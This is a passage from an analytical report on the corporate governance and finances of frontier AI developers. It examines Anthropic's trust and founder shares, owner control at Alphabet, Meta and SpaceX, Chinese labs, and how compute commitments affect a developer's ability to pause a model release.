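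Nobody knows how the staff would vote. Employees with equity may resist anything that would lower its value, but many also joined for the mission and could just as well back the trust against the founders. TechCrunch compared the rule to events at OpenAI in 2023, when employees' loyalty to Sam Altman helped reverse the board's decision to dismiss him. On that view, the rule formalises a power that OpenAI's staff exercised informally. A formal vote at least lets employees disagree with their managers without threatening to resign, provided the ballot is secret.

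### Vacancies and tied votes

When one of the trust's board seats is empty, the trust fills it under the same Class T right, but until then it loses its majority of the filled seats. Under the prospectus, the trust is entitled to a majority of the authorised seats, whether or not they are filled. In late October its directors held three of the six filled seats, so the board would split three to three if Razavi sided with the Amodeis.

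Before the listing, the chief executive broke tied board votes, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest. It is unclear whether he kept this power, but the certificate of incorporation adopted for the listing should settle this. Even without a casting vote, a tie would usually suit the executives, because a motion normally fails without a majority. Three directors who wanted to halt a release could not do so if the other three opposed them. The vacancy therefore weakens the trust in the disputes where its majority is supposed to count, and the trust itself is responsible for filling the seat.

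### If the founders leave or investors try to end the trust

The Class F share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have belonged to their joint company for 90 days. The founders can also choose to give it up ten years after the listing. The crypto news site Protos pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) that any four of the seven founders can control the vote. Because the rule counts a majority of the founders who remain, departures could concentrate power further while the share is in force. If only three founders were left, two could control the vote.

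Once Class F is gone, the trust has the most power. It still elects most of the board, and ordinary shareholders elect the rest. Directors would also be split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an arrangement companies once commonly used to defend against hostile takeovers. Someone who bought most of the Class A shares would have to wait years to win even the seats the trust does not control.

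Investors kept the power to dissolve the trust after the listing, but the threshold is very high. According to 凤凰网, the trust continues until 85% of ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until it decides to withdraw and the board approves. Holders of just over 15% of the eligible votes could therefore block a vote to end it. The founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic's shares, so if those shares count, they would need few other shareholders to block the vote. If the Class F share also counts, nobody could reach 85% without the founders.

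Public shareholders would gain little from ending the trust while the founders still have their special share, because the founders could probably elect the whole board. Ordinary shareholders take control only when Class T and Class F stock both no longer exist. Anthropic has also planned for someone who does not share its mission acquiring the Class T stock. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. That protection is limited because the directors' balancing duty is so loose.

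### How trustees are chosen and what they know

Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees have since chosen new ones by majority vote. They must first give notice to the nominating committee, on which Daniela Amodei sits. Under the 2023 design, they also had to consult the directors and the chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. These short terms let a majority drop a trustee for dissent as well as for poor performance.

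Four of the five positions are filled:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, who joined in the summer of 2026, is a former chair of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, is a Harvard astrophysicist who advises the US government on defence and technology.

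The fifth position has been empty since August. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, gave it up to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees are supposed to be financially disinterested, which is harder to rely on if they can move straight into a senior job at the company they oversee. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee, but an assessor could ask whether any waiting period applies.

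Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust is meant to have, but none of the four current trustees made a career in it. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". The board's safety and risk committee does not supply this expertise either, since its members in October were Narasimhan, who runs a drug company, and Liddell, a former finance executive and White House official. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, has an AI safety researcher, Paul Christiano, on its board.

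Anthropic has explained its choice of trustees mainly by AI's effects on society. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said that AI was becoming a defining factor in geopolitical competition and that the trust needed leaders who understood this. When Bernanke was appointed, Daniela Amodei said that AI may have larger economic effects than any other technology in modern history. This approach has some merit because the trustees' main job is to pick good directors, and people who have run large institutions may be better at that than researchers. But trustees deciding whether to replace a director over a release that may be dangerous need to know whether it is. Without a specialist among them, they depend on Anthropic's own staff or on advisers they hire.

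In early October, neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public, and loops raised the possibility that the voting agreement limits which directors the trust can appoint. Later that month Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, criticised Anthropic for courting investors while the trust's terms were still undisclosed. Anthropic answered some of these questions in its filing, which became public four days later. An assessor should still ask to see both agreements in full.

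### Protecting the mission or concentrating power

Supporters of the founder share see it as protection from shareholder pressure. Without it, shareholders who wanted faster growth could elect three directors, approve an attractive takeover once the board agreed to one, and pass proposals that put pressure on management. The company's commitments to pay for computing power make the pressure to grow especially strong, which makes this protection more important. Anthropic describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

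Shareholders have not usually suffered from such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that went public after 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The structure may not be the cause of the higher returns, because the most sought-after companies are also the ones that can insist on unequal votes. The figures also do not measure whether founders kept their promises to anyone other than investors.

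Critics see a small group with very little accountability. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Dario Amodei owned about 2% of the company, one of the smallest stakes in decades for a founder-CEO taking a company public. Shareholders cannot vote the founders out, and the founders do not have to agree with the trust about what the mission requires. Even Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder and at Anthropic since January 2021, has no part in the Class F vote.

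Both readings are right, but about different threats. The founder share and the trust reinforce each other against outside shareholders, though the founder share adds less protection than it seems to, because the trust already kept most board seats out of investors' control. The trust is also the only strong internal check on the founders, and the listing weakened it. The founders gained control of the seat that preferred stockholders used to fill, and the trust lost its unconditional right to one of its four seats.

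How much this matters depends on whether the founders or the trustees are more likely to put safety first when it is expensive. Frazier called the selection of the trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and relying on the founders is a similar gamble. Some critics doubt the whole approach, including a scholar quoted by Fortune who argues that OpenAI's mission guardians made safety worse in 2023. Anthropic's trustees have not yet faced a comparable public test. Their choice for the empty board seat, and how long they take to make it, will be the first evidence of how they use their power.

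## Developers controlled by a founder, a parent company or a fund

Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI have no mission guardian, a person or body with the power to put a company's stated mission ahead of its investors' wishes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, as does Elon Musk at SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where two founders together hold a majority. At these companies, keeping a dangerous model unreleased depends on whether anyone can overrule the person in charge. The companies differ on this more than their similar share structures suggest.

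### DeepMind's attempts at independence

DeepMind once had something close to a mission guardian, at least on paper. Google bought the London start-up in January 2014 for $600 million. DeepMind had plenty of cash and did not need to sell, so its co-founder Demis Hassabis could bargain. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's magazine investigation published about five years later, reported that the two companies had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the sale. Under the agreement, if DeepMind ever created AGI, an Ethics Board would control the core technology, and Google could not take control of it alone.

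The companies never published the Ethics Board's membership, but a source told Hodson that all three DeepMind founders sat on it. The board was therefore better placed to protect the technology from Google than from DeepMind. Hodson's account of the contract also rests on an anonymous source, and DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about it. Because the agreement covered AGI, Google could presumably use anything less advanced as it liked.

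Hassabis also had informal power, since many of his researchers felt more loyal to him than to Google and could have left for a rival. But DeepMind needed Google's money. In 2017, DeepMind lost £282 million and billed other Alphabet companies only £54 million for its services.

A parent company can easily remove an overseer, as happened at DeepMind's health division. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder, had set up an independent panel of British health and technology figures to review the division's work, which used hospital patients' records. In November 2018 Google created its own health business and took over the team behind DeepMind's main medical app. The panel closed because it was tied to the old division.

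DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating for more independence. The options included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. The founders argued that no single corporation should control such powerful technology, while Google objected that it had already invested too much. Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work from then on. It is unclear whether the 2014 agreement still has any force.

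In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both. The merged laboratory builds Gemini, the model behind many of Google's products. Hassabis gained influence within Google, but DeepMind no longer had the separation from Google that he had negotiated in 2014.

### Google DeepMind under Alphabet

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten and its Class C shares carry none. On 6 April 2026 Larry Page held 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin held 25.3%, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Together they had 52.7%, enough to elect the whole board. If they disagreed, each would need support from other shareholders to win a majority of all votes.

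Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, is not a founder and holds less than 1% of the votes. Seven of the ten directors count as independent, including the chair, John Hennessy. The board can overrule Pichai, for example by ordering him to delay a model it thought dangerous, and he could not use his own shares to replace the directors. Nobody inside Alphabet can overrule Page and Brin for long if they agree with each other.

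A head of Google DeepMind who wanted to hold back a model against Pichai's wishes would be in a weaker position. The 2014 agreement might have supported a refusal if the model counted as AGI, but today they would have to persuade Pichai or the board, or threaten to resign.

In October 2025 Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee, made up entirely of independent directors, to help it oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. Safety concerns can reach the board through this committee, but Alphabet does not describe it as having its own power to halt a release, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has.

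Alphabet's 2026 ballot included proposals from outside shareholders on board oversight of AI and on giving every share one vote (Boardroom Alpha, 2026). The board opposed all ten shareholder proposals on the ballot, and all of them failed at the June meeting.

### Meta

Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that he held 60.8% of the votes on 1 April 2026, although he controlled only about 13% of the shares. Like Page and Brin, he owns Class B stock with ten votes a share.

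Eleven of the twelve directors nominated to Meta's board in 2026 met the company's test of independence. The board says it oversees the development of frontier models, and it set up a risk and strategy committee in 2025. The directors could vote to withhold a model they thought too dangerous, but Zuckerberg could replace them all at the next annual election without anyone else's votes. Their strongest option would be to resign publicly, which might alarm regulators and staff enough to change his mind.

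Some directors may also hope for a job at the company. Dina Powell McCormick left Meta's board for its management team and now helps lead Meta Compute, its computing infrastructure business. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar similarly left Anthropic's trust for a job at the company, but the trust at least chooses its own members.

Shareholder votes at Meta show how little influence outside shareholders have. In ICCR's *Meta SEC Filing* (2026), investors arguing for a proposal on antisemitism and hate calculate that more than 46% of the votes cast by shareholders other than Zuckerberg supported it in 2025. The same level of support among those shareholders would come to about 18% of all votes, assuming full turnout and the April 2026 shareholdings.

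Meta does not publish voting results by share class, so investors have to estimate how each class voted. The board opposed a 2026 proposal to start publishing these results. Shareholders rejected the outside investors' proposals at that year's meeting, according to Barchart (2026).

Zuckerberg has used his freedom to reorganise Meta's AI work quickly. In June 2025 he brought its AI teams together as Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, after Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Wang's company, Scale AI. Meta split the new organisation into four groups in August and cut about 600 of its jobs in October. None of these changes required the consent of a body with a duty to a public mission, and a decision to move or close a safety team would not require it either.

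### xAI and SpaceX

xAI, Musk's AI company, began with more formal protection for its mission than Google DeepMind or Meta has now. Musk incorporated it in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary company, and a month later it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC. The Future of Life Institute notes that Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that drifts from its mission, whereas Delaware's attorney general has no such power over PBCs. xAI's original form was therefore stronger on this point than that of Anthropic, which is a Delaware PBC.

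xAI was a benefit corporation for thirteen months, and few people noticed when it amended its charter to drop that status. The institute's own review still listed xAI as a benefit corporation in summer 2025, an error corrected in the next edition. Because xAI's owner could drop the status without telling anyone, it did little to protect the company's mission. OpenAI, by contrast, had to negotiate publicly with two attorneys general because a charity controlled it.

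xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each deal. SpaceX then sold shares to the public in June.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the terms of that sale, one of the largest share sales in history. Class A shares, which the public bought, have one vote each, and Class B shares have ten. Class B holders also elect a majority of the directors on their own. Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the listing. According to the prospectus, he would hold 82.3% afterwards if the underwriters, the banks selling the stock, used their full option to buy extra shares. SpaceX (2026) announced that they did.

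Nobody at SpaceX can withhold a model for long against Musk's wishes. Meta's directors could dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive before he replaced them, but at SpaceX only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, and he controls that vote. Pension fund officials objected to this arrangement in a letter reported by Fortune (2026).

Musk could also sell much of his stake without losing control of the board. According to New Space Economy (2026), Class B shares turn into Class A when sold, and only Musk, his family and designated entities can receive new ones. If he sold Class B shares until he had 30% of the total vote, he would still choose most of the directors as long as he held most of the remaining Class B shares.

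Shareholders who thought a release reckless would have few options. They would have to take a dispute to arbitration, with no jury and no class action, and less of the evidence would become public than in court. To put forward a proposal, they must hold $1 million of stock or 3% of the company. Musk also has an incentive to pursue growth. In January 2026 SpaceX granted him a billion shares, which he receives in stages if the company reaches set market values and establishes a Mars colony of at least a million people.

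### Microsoft AI

Microsoft AI builds its own models as well as using OpenAI's, though it is not among the five clear frontier developers. Suleyman, who had set up DeepMind's health panel, has run the division since 2024. A revised agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself, and Suleyman announced a "superintelligence" team the following month. Microsoft publishes its own rules for models with dangerous capabilities and can change them without the agreement of any outside body.

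Suleyman could not release a model if Microsoft's chief executive told him to wait, and the board could overrule the chief executive. Microsoft has one class of voting stock, and no shareholder is close to holding a majority. Directors who stopped a release would have to defend the decision to investors, but no single person could remove them for it. Microsoft has the most ordinary corporate structure of the companies discussed here, and its board is the hardest for one person to defeat, but its directors still owe their duties to shareholders.

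### DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and initially funded it with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had also founded. Early on, DeepSeek therefore had no venture capital investors pressing it for revenue and no outside shareholders with a right to question its decisions. No public information suggests that anyone inside the company could make Liang withhold a model.

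Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Companies listed there must publish audited accounts, so outsiders can learn more about these two than about DeepSeek. Independent directors must also fill at least a third of the board. MiniMax has weighted voting rights, which give some shares extra votes, as at Meta. Neither company has a known mission guardian. The Future of Life Institute classes Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud simply as for-profit companies.

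The Chinese state can block a release even if the developer's owners want it. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules focus largely on content and do not cover models that a company uses only internally. An order to withdraw a model also would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

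The state has influence as an investor too. Funds linked to local governments, including those of Hangzhou and Zhuhai, invested in Zhipu before it listed. These investments do not prove that officials direct the company's decisions about models, but informal instructions would leave little public trace. An assessor can be confident that Beijing could stop a Chinese developer, but much less confident that it would do so over a danger such as a model's advice on growing a virus.

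### The case for control by an owner

Alphabet and Meta can afford the three-month delay in the earlier virus example, which costs $600 million. Alphabet made a net profit of $132 billion in 2025, so it would earn that much in less than two days. Meta's operating profit of $83 billion would cover it in less than three. Neither company has to persuade new investors to fund its next model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have both depended on repeated fundraising. Owners of a large existing business also have more to lose from a disaster.

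This argument is weaker for SpaceX, which needs outside money even though Musk's control protects him from being outvoted. Its Starlink satellite internet service brought in nearly 70% of revenue in 2025, but the AI business lost $6.4 billion and the company as a whole lost $4.9 billion, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* (2026). SpaceX turned to the stock market, but Fortune (2026) calculated that more than three-quarters of the expected proceeds were already committed, partly to repaying debt held by xAI's investors. That left less than $18 billion for expanding its AI infrastructure. SpaceX also sells computing power to Anthropic, a competitor, under a contract worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

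Control by one person also makes responsibility clear. If Meta releases a dangerous model, Zuckerberg cannot plausibly blame the board. At OpenAI, the chief executive, the company's board and the Foundation's safety committee could each blame the others. A founder with this control could also hold a model back for a year even if every other shareholder objected. Meta's board similarly defends the company's share structure on the grounds that it lets management focus on the long term.

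But clear responsibility does little good if nobody can act on it. Shareholders cannot dismiss Zuckerberg or Musk, so only courts, regulators, customers and employees can hold them to account, and most of these can respond only after a release. A founder can also abandon his restraint at any time. An employee who thinks a release is dangerous can appeal to the safety committee at OpenAI, or to directors chosen by the trust at Anthropic, but at Meta and SpaceX every internal appeal ends with someone the founder can replace.

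The gap may be smaller in practice, because OpenAI's guardians are mostly the company's own directors and Anthropic's have not been publicly tested. Whether the chief executive also controls the votes may matter more to an assessor than whether the company has a mission guardian. Alphabet and Microsoft have no guardian, but their boards could stop a chief executive without losing their seats. Neither board has a special duty to put public safety first, so it would also need a reason to intervene.

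## How to read a developer's compute spending

A developer's compute bills limit what its board can afford to do, whoever controls the board. Anthropic had contracts worth about $900 billion when it listed, most of them for compute, while its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. The $900 billion includes payments due as late as 2045 and some that may never fall due, so the gap is less alarming than it looks. To judge whether a developer could afford to hold back a model, an assessor needs to know what the compute is for and when the company has to pay for it.

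### Training, research and serving customers

Developers use compute in three ways. A final training run produces a model that the company releases. Other research includes running small-scale experiments, generating artificial training data and training models that the company never releases. Serving, also called inference, means running finished models for customers.

Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute, including final training runs, and about $2 billion on serving. These totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they rely on projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs separately. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the probable number of chips by the length of the run and an hourly rental price. All the final runs together came to about $500 million, a tenth of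 the research and development total.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used the documents that both companies published when they listed in Hong Kong. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one family of video models, and it falls to about 12% without that family.

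These shares matter to regulators because California and New York define a frontier model by the operations used to train it. By Denain and Wu's formula, 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia's H800 chips, running at 30% of their peak speed, take about 94 million chip-hours, or roughly $190 million at $2 an hour. OpenAI spent more than twenty times that amount on research and development compute in 2024, most of it on work other than final training runs. A regulator who watches only the large training runs will miss most of what a developer's researchers are doing.

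Research compute is discretionary. Managers decide what to train and which experiments to run, and a developer that pauses this work can go on selling the models it already has. The compute used to serve customers depends on sales, so cutting it means turning customers away. A developer that doubles its research spending is probably trying to build more capable models faster, while one whose spending doubles because it has twice as many customers is not necessarily building anything more dangerous. Compute promised to safety research also comes out of the research budget, where managers can most easily take it back.

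The boundary is getting harder to draw because developers now use their own models to write code and run experiments. This use is technically inference, but managers can stop it as freely as they can stop a training run. An assessor should therefore ask who is using the compute, as well as whether it is used for training or inference.

Accounting differences also make the split hard to compare across companies. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic records all the revenue from these sales and pays for the compute. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute, so its serving costs looked smaller. A developer may also be unable to move this compute to research, because the cloud company controls it.

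### Money spent, invested and promised

News reports often compare three different kinds of figure. Spending is the cost of the compute a company used in a given period. Capital expenditure is what it paid for chips and buildings that will last for years, and a commitment is a contract to pay for future capacity.

Two developers with the same chips can report very different spending, depending on whether they buy or rent them. Suppose a cluster of chips costs $10 billion and lasts five years. A developer that buys it reports $10 billion of capital expenditure upfront, then a cost of $2 billion a year as the chips wear out. A developer that rents it for five years at $2.6 billion a year reports no capital expenditure, but has $13 billion of commitments on the day it signs.

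Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was almost $10 billion, 77% higher than the previous quarter's, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a close reading of the company's revised filing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) found that OpenAI's spending was growing more slowly, about tripling each year.

Anthropic's split between research and serving is less clear. For 2025, Epoch AI used press reports of the company's projections to estimate about $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for serving. For the first half of 2026, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion of compute and infrastructure for research and development. Those figures add up to more than the total in Zinner (2026),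 *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, which puts all compute and infrastructure costs at 55% of $16.3 billion in revenue, or about $9 billion. The $9.7 billion may include research costs other than compute. If the $2.4 billion is right, nearly three-quarters of the $9 billion went to research and other uses, such as serving people who don't pay.

Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 is about three times what it spent in 2025. OpenAI expects the research part to keep growing. It plans to spend $121 billion on research compute in 2028, according to OODA Loop's summary of forecasts that OpenAI gave investors.

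Figures for the other three developers are mostly capital expenditure by their parent companies. In May, 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported Alphabet's guidance for 2026 as $175 billion to $185 billion. That money also pays for Google Search, YouTube and the cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the combined capital expenditure of large technology companies, including Meta, at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier laboratories at Google and Meta may use about half of their parents' compute, but with wide uncertainty. Its estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranged from the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

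SpaceX's figures are also misleading, because some of the money it invests in data centres helps to build Claude rather than SpaceXAI's own models. Its sales of computing power to Anthropic brought in $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than a third of its revenue, if Bloomberg was right to identify Anthropic as an unnamed customer in SpaceX's accounts.

### Why the totals for Anthropic differ

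Between August and November 2026, the published totals for Anthropic's commitments rose from $517 billion to $901 billion. New contracts explain part of the rise, but much of it comes from different ways of counting:

- The $517 billion is an upper estimate by The Information of the compute agreements Anthropic entered into over the eleven months to August. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite it in a paper on who can stop a frontier developer. The estimate came before Anthropic's filing and missed later deals.
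- Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, took the $417 billion of leases in the October filing, which start in 2026 or 2027, and added $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.
- Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, added up seven contracts in the same filing and got $630 billion, of which 70%, or $441 billion, was non-cancellable.
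- Kahn combined at least $475 billion of cloud contracts with leases for chips and reached as much as $750 billion. Mowshowitz put the compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.
- Anthropic gave its own total for purchases and leases of every kind in two amendments in November. It was $895.4 billion in the first and $900.9 billion in the second, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports.

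Careful readers of one October filing arrived at totals more than $200 billion apart. Anthropic's own figure of $895.4 billion is the most complete, but it mixes firm promises with conditional ones. About $213.8 billion of it depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or comes with a right to terminate. The remaining $680 billion or so is firmer.

Even firm spending commitments can depend on delivery. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. But it pays only as the suppliers deliver that capacity. If a data centre opens a year late, Anthropic pays later and has less compute than it planned.

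The headline value of a compute contract can be much larger than the amount a developer is obliged to pay. Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini, but Cape Fear Advisors notes that either side can end them on 90 days' notice once initial periods expire in January and March 2027. At the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay a little over $9 billion during a notice period.

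### Renting and owning data centres

Anthropic's capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, as Tully found, because other companies own most of the computing infrastructure it uses. In an ordinary cloud contract, the supplier buys the chips, houses them and provides the power, and the developer pays for access. Anthropic is now adding a second method, Anthropic Direct, in which it leases the chips itself and puts them in dedicated buildings that partners run. Rent under the first of these equipment leases is $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest.

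Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such deal. A company created for the purpose agreed to borrow $34.5 billion from investors to buy TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. It leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which supplies the equipment, covers much of any remaining loss. Other companies borrowed a further $15.2 billion to build five data centres for the same project. Anthropic can use nearly $50 billion of equipment and buildings without buying them, but it can't return the chips when it wants to slow down.

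Developers that own their chips have more freedom to redirect them than those that rent. If Google DeepMind paused a training run, Alphabet could use the chips for its other products or rent them to cloud customers. Anthropic could move rented chips from research to serving its own customers, but it would need permission in its contracts to rent them to anyone else. But an owner has already paid for its chips and loses money if they become obsolete early, while a renter on a short contract can stop renting them.

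Renting from competitors brings another risk. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build their own AI products, and Anthropic warned in its filing that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". The same companies are Anthropic shareholders, and some suppliers have offered to lend it money.

In August, Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of compute. But in October, *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) described growing fear and exasperation among lenders. Elon Musk wrote the same month that debt markets had almost closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Musk is not a neutral observer, because his company competes for the same money and customers. However, Anthropic added a similar warning to its November filing, that partners who can't borrow may deliver capacity late or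 not at all. If credit tightened, Anthropic would spend less of the conditional $213.8 billion and get less compute.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

A developer has to order capacity before it knows how much it will sell. As Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains, buying too much eats into profits, while buying too little sends customers to rivals. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said that very small changes in monthly growth lead to very different outcomes within a year or two. For example, revenue that grows 10% a month will be almost ten times as large after two years. At 8% a month it will be just over six times as large, and a company that ordered capacity for 10% growth will have far too much.

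Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver. That is around 1% of its own commitments. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum, which would narrow the gap.

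Fixed compute costs magnify both good and bad results. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute. A year later, revenue had grown fourteenfold and much of the capacity was already under contract, so by the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. That fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, because demand exceeded the capacity under long-term contracts and Anthropic bought $5 billion of more expensive short-term capacity. This spending and an accounting charge for matching donations contributed to an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, even though revenue rose by 47%.

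### How long the money lasts

Figures in Anthropic's final prospectus can be used to compare the money it expected to raise with the bills it has to pay. According to Zinner, the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and the private share sale alongside it. About $70.7 billion of its commitments falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, or $5.9 billion a month. At that rate, the proceeds alone would pay these bills for about 20 months.

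Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion (slightly more than the $16.8 billion in earlier press reports), or $67.8 billion a year at that rate. Its adjusted operating margin of 15% implies that staff and other non-compute costs were about $4.5 billion in the quarter, or $18 billion a year, excluding items such as pay in shares. The table shows the result at the third quarter's rate of sales and with sales 30% lower.

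| Over twelve months | Revenue at third-quarter rate | Revenue 30% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $67.8 billion | $47.5 billion |
| Commitments due | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| Share of commitments that revenue covers | 96% | 67% |
| Other running costs (estimate) | $18 billion | $18 billion |
| Shortfall | $21 billion | $41 billion |
| Time the $117 billion would cover the shortfall | about 5½ years | under 3 years |

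The calculation underestimates sales. Cape Fear Advisors projected revenue of $81.7 billion over the following four quarters if growth kept slowing, and $193.6 billion if it held the third quarter's pace. Even the lower figure exceeds the commitments due. Some running costs would also fall if sales did.

It is too optimistic about later years, because the bills grow. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030. Subtracting the first year's $70.7 billion leaves an average of about $117 billion a year, as much as the whole share sale raised. Revenue would have to rise more than 70% from the third-quarter rate to cover those bills alone. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

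### What the bills do to the price of a pause

Without long contracts, a developer that stopped training new models could also stop paying for research compute. If 60% of Anthropic's $70.7 billion were for research, a six-month halt would save about $21 billion, enough to make up for a large loss of sales. A developer that can't cancel its contracts would save nothing by halting. Its managers could still choose how to use the research compute, but they would have little choice about paying for it.

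A pause also threatens the growth a developer needs to make later payments. Customers who can leave at short notice may move to a rival with a newer model, while the developer's bills keep rising. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the companies will be unable to slow down because the money behind frontier AI "bets on speed".

That conclusion is too strong for a short delay. In the earlier virus example, holding back a model for three months cost $600 million. Anthropic's commitments cost that much every three days, and its share sale raised so much that $600 million is only about half a percent of the total, so a director would be wrong to claim that the compute bills made such a delay unaffordable.

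Anthropic could probably afford a much longer pause. Before the offering it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments by Tully's count, or $131 billion by Mowshowitz's. The offering raised that to roughly $240 billion. If a year-long pause cut revenue to 30% below the third-quarter rate, the $41 billion shortfall would use about a sixth of that money. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its purchases around a low-growth case, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

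Using idle research chips to serve customers would reduce the loss further. In April 2026 Anthropic had so little spare capacity that paying users ran into limits and outages. Halting training at a time like that could even raise revenue for a few months, until customers began to want newer models.

The commitments therefore limit how long a developer can pause more than whether it can pause. In late 2026, Anthropic can afford a one-year pause, but it could not afford several years without growth unless it renegotiated its contracts or the conditional ones lapsed. OpenAI may have less room, since it expected to burn $85 billion in cash in 2028 even after almost doubling its sales that year, and a company losing that much needs continued funding from investors. An assessor should ask any developer for its firm payments in each year, to compare with its cash in hand, and for any contract terms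 that let it postpone delivery or rent out capacity it doesn't need.

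## How investors, suppliers and employees gain power over decisions

In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days investors, a supplier and employees had helped to get him reinstated, although none of them had a vote on the matter. Directors depend on people who can withhold money, computing power or labour, as well as on whoever elects them. An assessor therefore needs to know who could make a board's decision impractical by withholding these resources.

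### Influence without a board majority

Money turns into influence through at least seven channels:

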